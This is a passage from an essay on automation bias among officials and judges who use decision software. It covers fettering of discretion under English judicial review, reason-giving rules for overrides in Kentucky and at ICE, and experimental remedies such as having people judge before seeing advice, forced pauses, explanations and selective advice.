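English courts can overturn an official's decision because of how she reached it, even if she could lawfully have chosen that outcome. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, suggest several grounds that might cover automation bias. An official may have ignored something relevant, failed to inquire properly into the facts, or "fettered" her discretion by following a rule or someone else's view without considering the case herself.

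In a 1970 case, a housing minister refused permission to quarry because his policy was to say no whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal, since he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. A caseworker who accepts whatever her software recommends is in a similar position, but when Kazim and Tomlinson wrote, courts had not yet applied this principle to automation bias.

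If a detained man's file contains a medical report that the official never considered, his lawyer can point to the omission without proving its cause. It is much harder to prove that an official deferred to software when her decision looks reasonable on paper. Kazim and Tomlinson expect the evidence to come from data on how often officials depart from the software's recommendations, but the government may not collect this data in enough detail or make it public. Even with the data, the lawyer would have to show that officials who accepted most recommendations were deferring to the software rather than agreeing with it.

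Zerilli and colleagues add that an official who relies blindly on a company's software may be improperly delegating her decision to its developers. They found that procedural fairness questions arising from automation bias had not become a major concern in any of the six countries they examined, including the United States, Germany and Australia. They recommend dividing work between people and machines and effectively barring people from interfering with the machine's output, which is hard to reconcile with their legal warning. The advice makes sense when the machine is adding up points, but if its output is the decision itself, an official who follows the advice may be fettering her discretion.

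Kentucky and ICE asked for reasons only when someone departed from the recommendation. A good argument for this rule is that the recorded reasons at least give auditors a place to start when they check overrides for bias. Kazim and Tomlinson describe an earlier version of Albright's study, which found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommendation and set harsher conditions for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

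Requiring judges to give reasons only when they depart from a recommendation makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a fixed burden on every departure shifts a judge's threshold toward the recommendation. If she has to give a reason whatever she decides, the burden applies to both choices and cancels out, so her threshold returns to normal.

Asking for reasons every time takes a lot of time, though. Suppose an office accepts 900 of 1,000 recommendations and each explanation takes two minutes. Explaining the overrides takes a little over three hours, while explaining every decision takes more than 33. Staff would probably start pasting in the same sentence. A quicker option would be to require reasons in a random tenth of cases, chosen after the official has decided, so that accepting and rejecting a recommendation are equally likely to create extra work.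 This is only a suggestion, and no trial supports it. It would fail if auditors read only the overrides, as ICE's inspectors did.

Better evidence supports holding people accountable for their accuracy. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students showed less automation bias when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In related research, professional pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. The finding about pilots is weaker evidence, because pilots who are already careful may be more likely to feel accountable.

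All of this took place in flight simulators, where the students had to answer for errors in either direction, unlike a judge whose critics notice only releases that go badly. To seek the same benefit, a court could have someone check a random sample of decisions against the case files, including detentions and cases where the judge followed the tool.

### Changing how people receive advice

Other remedies leave the law alone and change what appears on the screen, or when. Researchers have tested most of them only in experiments.

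| Change | Where researchers have tested it | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Online experiments and one with veterinary radiologists | People may make less use of good advice |
| A forced pause | Online experiment | Time and user satisfaction |
| Explanations | Online experiments | Time to read them, and wrong advice can become more convincing |
| Advice only when it is likely to help | One large experiment | The tool must judge when a person needs help |
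| Equal effort for accepting and rejecting | No direct test | Extra work on each acceptance |
| A prediction without a recommendation | Pilots in a simulator, and a policy change in Kentucky | Policymakers lose some influence |

Systems used by officials typically show their rating first and ask the official to confirm or change it, so she never has to state her own judgment. In the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, reversing that order protected people's first judgment from wrong advice but did little to protect their final one. In the larger experiment, 24 percent of those who saw the AI's ratings first went along with at least one of the three wrong ones, compared with 21 percent of those who judged first. That difference could easily be due to chance.

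Seeing correct ratings first helped people only in the smaller experiment, but the difference there was large. Of the people who had seen the ratings, 63 percent correctly judged both cases where the AI was right, compared with 35 percent of those who hadn't yet seen them.

Agudo and colleagues suggest reversing the roles as well as the order. The official would decide, the software would flag possible mistakes, and another person or a committee would settle disagreements. Reviewing only the disputed cases would save effort, but it would miss every case in which the official and the software made the same mistake. The reviewer might also side with the software if she knew which answer came from it.

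Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of making people think in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), the meal-choice experiment mentioned earlier. Some of their 199 participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who got each suggestion with a simple explanation, though none of the designs eliminated over-reliance. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may not be the ones who most need the help.

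User satisfaction matters even in court, because people who dislike a safeguard often find a way around it. Pennsylvania's judges ignored a tool they considered a waste of time, and many Claude Code users switched off its permission prompts. A 30-second pause would also make a Dane County bail hearing 7 to 17 percent longer. A caseworker with 60 recommendations a day would lose half an hour to such pauses, and she could spend that time on email instead of considering the recommendations.

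In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's findings took no longer than the others, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rated its advice as less useful. The safeguard again seems to have made people more independent without making them better at recognizing errors. This is tentative with only 19 participants, but they were professionals doing something close to their normal work.

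Explanations could help people reject wrong recommendations, because a bad explanation can reveal a bad answer. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced agreement with wrong answers when they made checking much easier. In the meal experiment, simple explanations were less effective than making people think first. A fluent explanation can also make wrong advice more persuasive. An explanation that only lists the factors behind a score may do little for a judge, who would still have to find out whether those factors were recorded correctly and what they left out. The assistant for debt cases looks more useful because it links to the filings, but the experiment didn't compare versions with and without the links.

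Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, designed an algorithm that aims to give advice only when it is likely to help the user. In a large experiment, people decided better with selective advice than with constant advice. This is close to the strategic withholding that McLaughlin and Spiess modeled, and it spares people from reading advice they don't need. In court, however, the algorithm has to predict where a judge is likely to go wrong, which is difficult if nobody learns how the defendants she jails would have behaved.

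In a system like IPIC, it would be simple to make accepting and rejecting a recommendation equally easy. But officials save effort mainly by not reading the file, so this change would probably matter only in close cases.

Some field evidence on showing judges predictions without recommendations comes from Kentucky, which added a recommendation when judges could already hear the predictions. Albright found that the recommendation led to more releases without money bail among low- and moderate-risk defendants. A court that dropped such a recommendation might see a similar drop in these releases, unless judges had already absorbed the policy or gone back to their old habits.

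Fewer of these defendants would then go home without paying, which is a loss if the legislature was right to want more releases. Removing a recommendation to jail could have the opposite effect. The score itself would still have an influence without a recommendation. The people who saw altered COMPAS scores got no recommendation, and the false scores still shifted their ratings.
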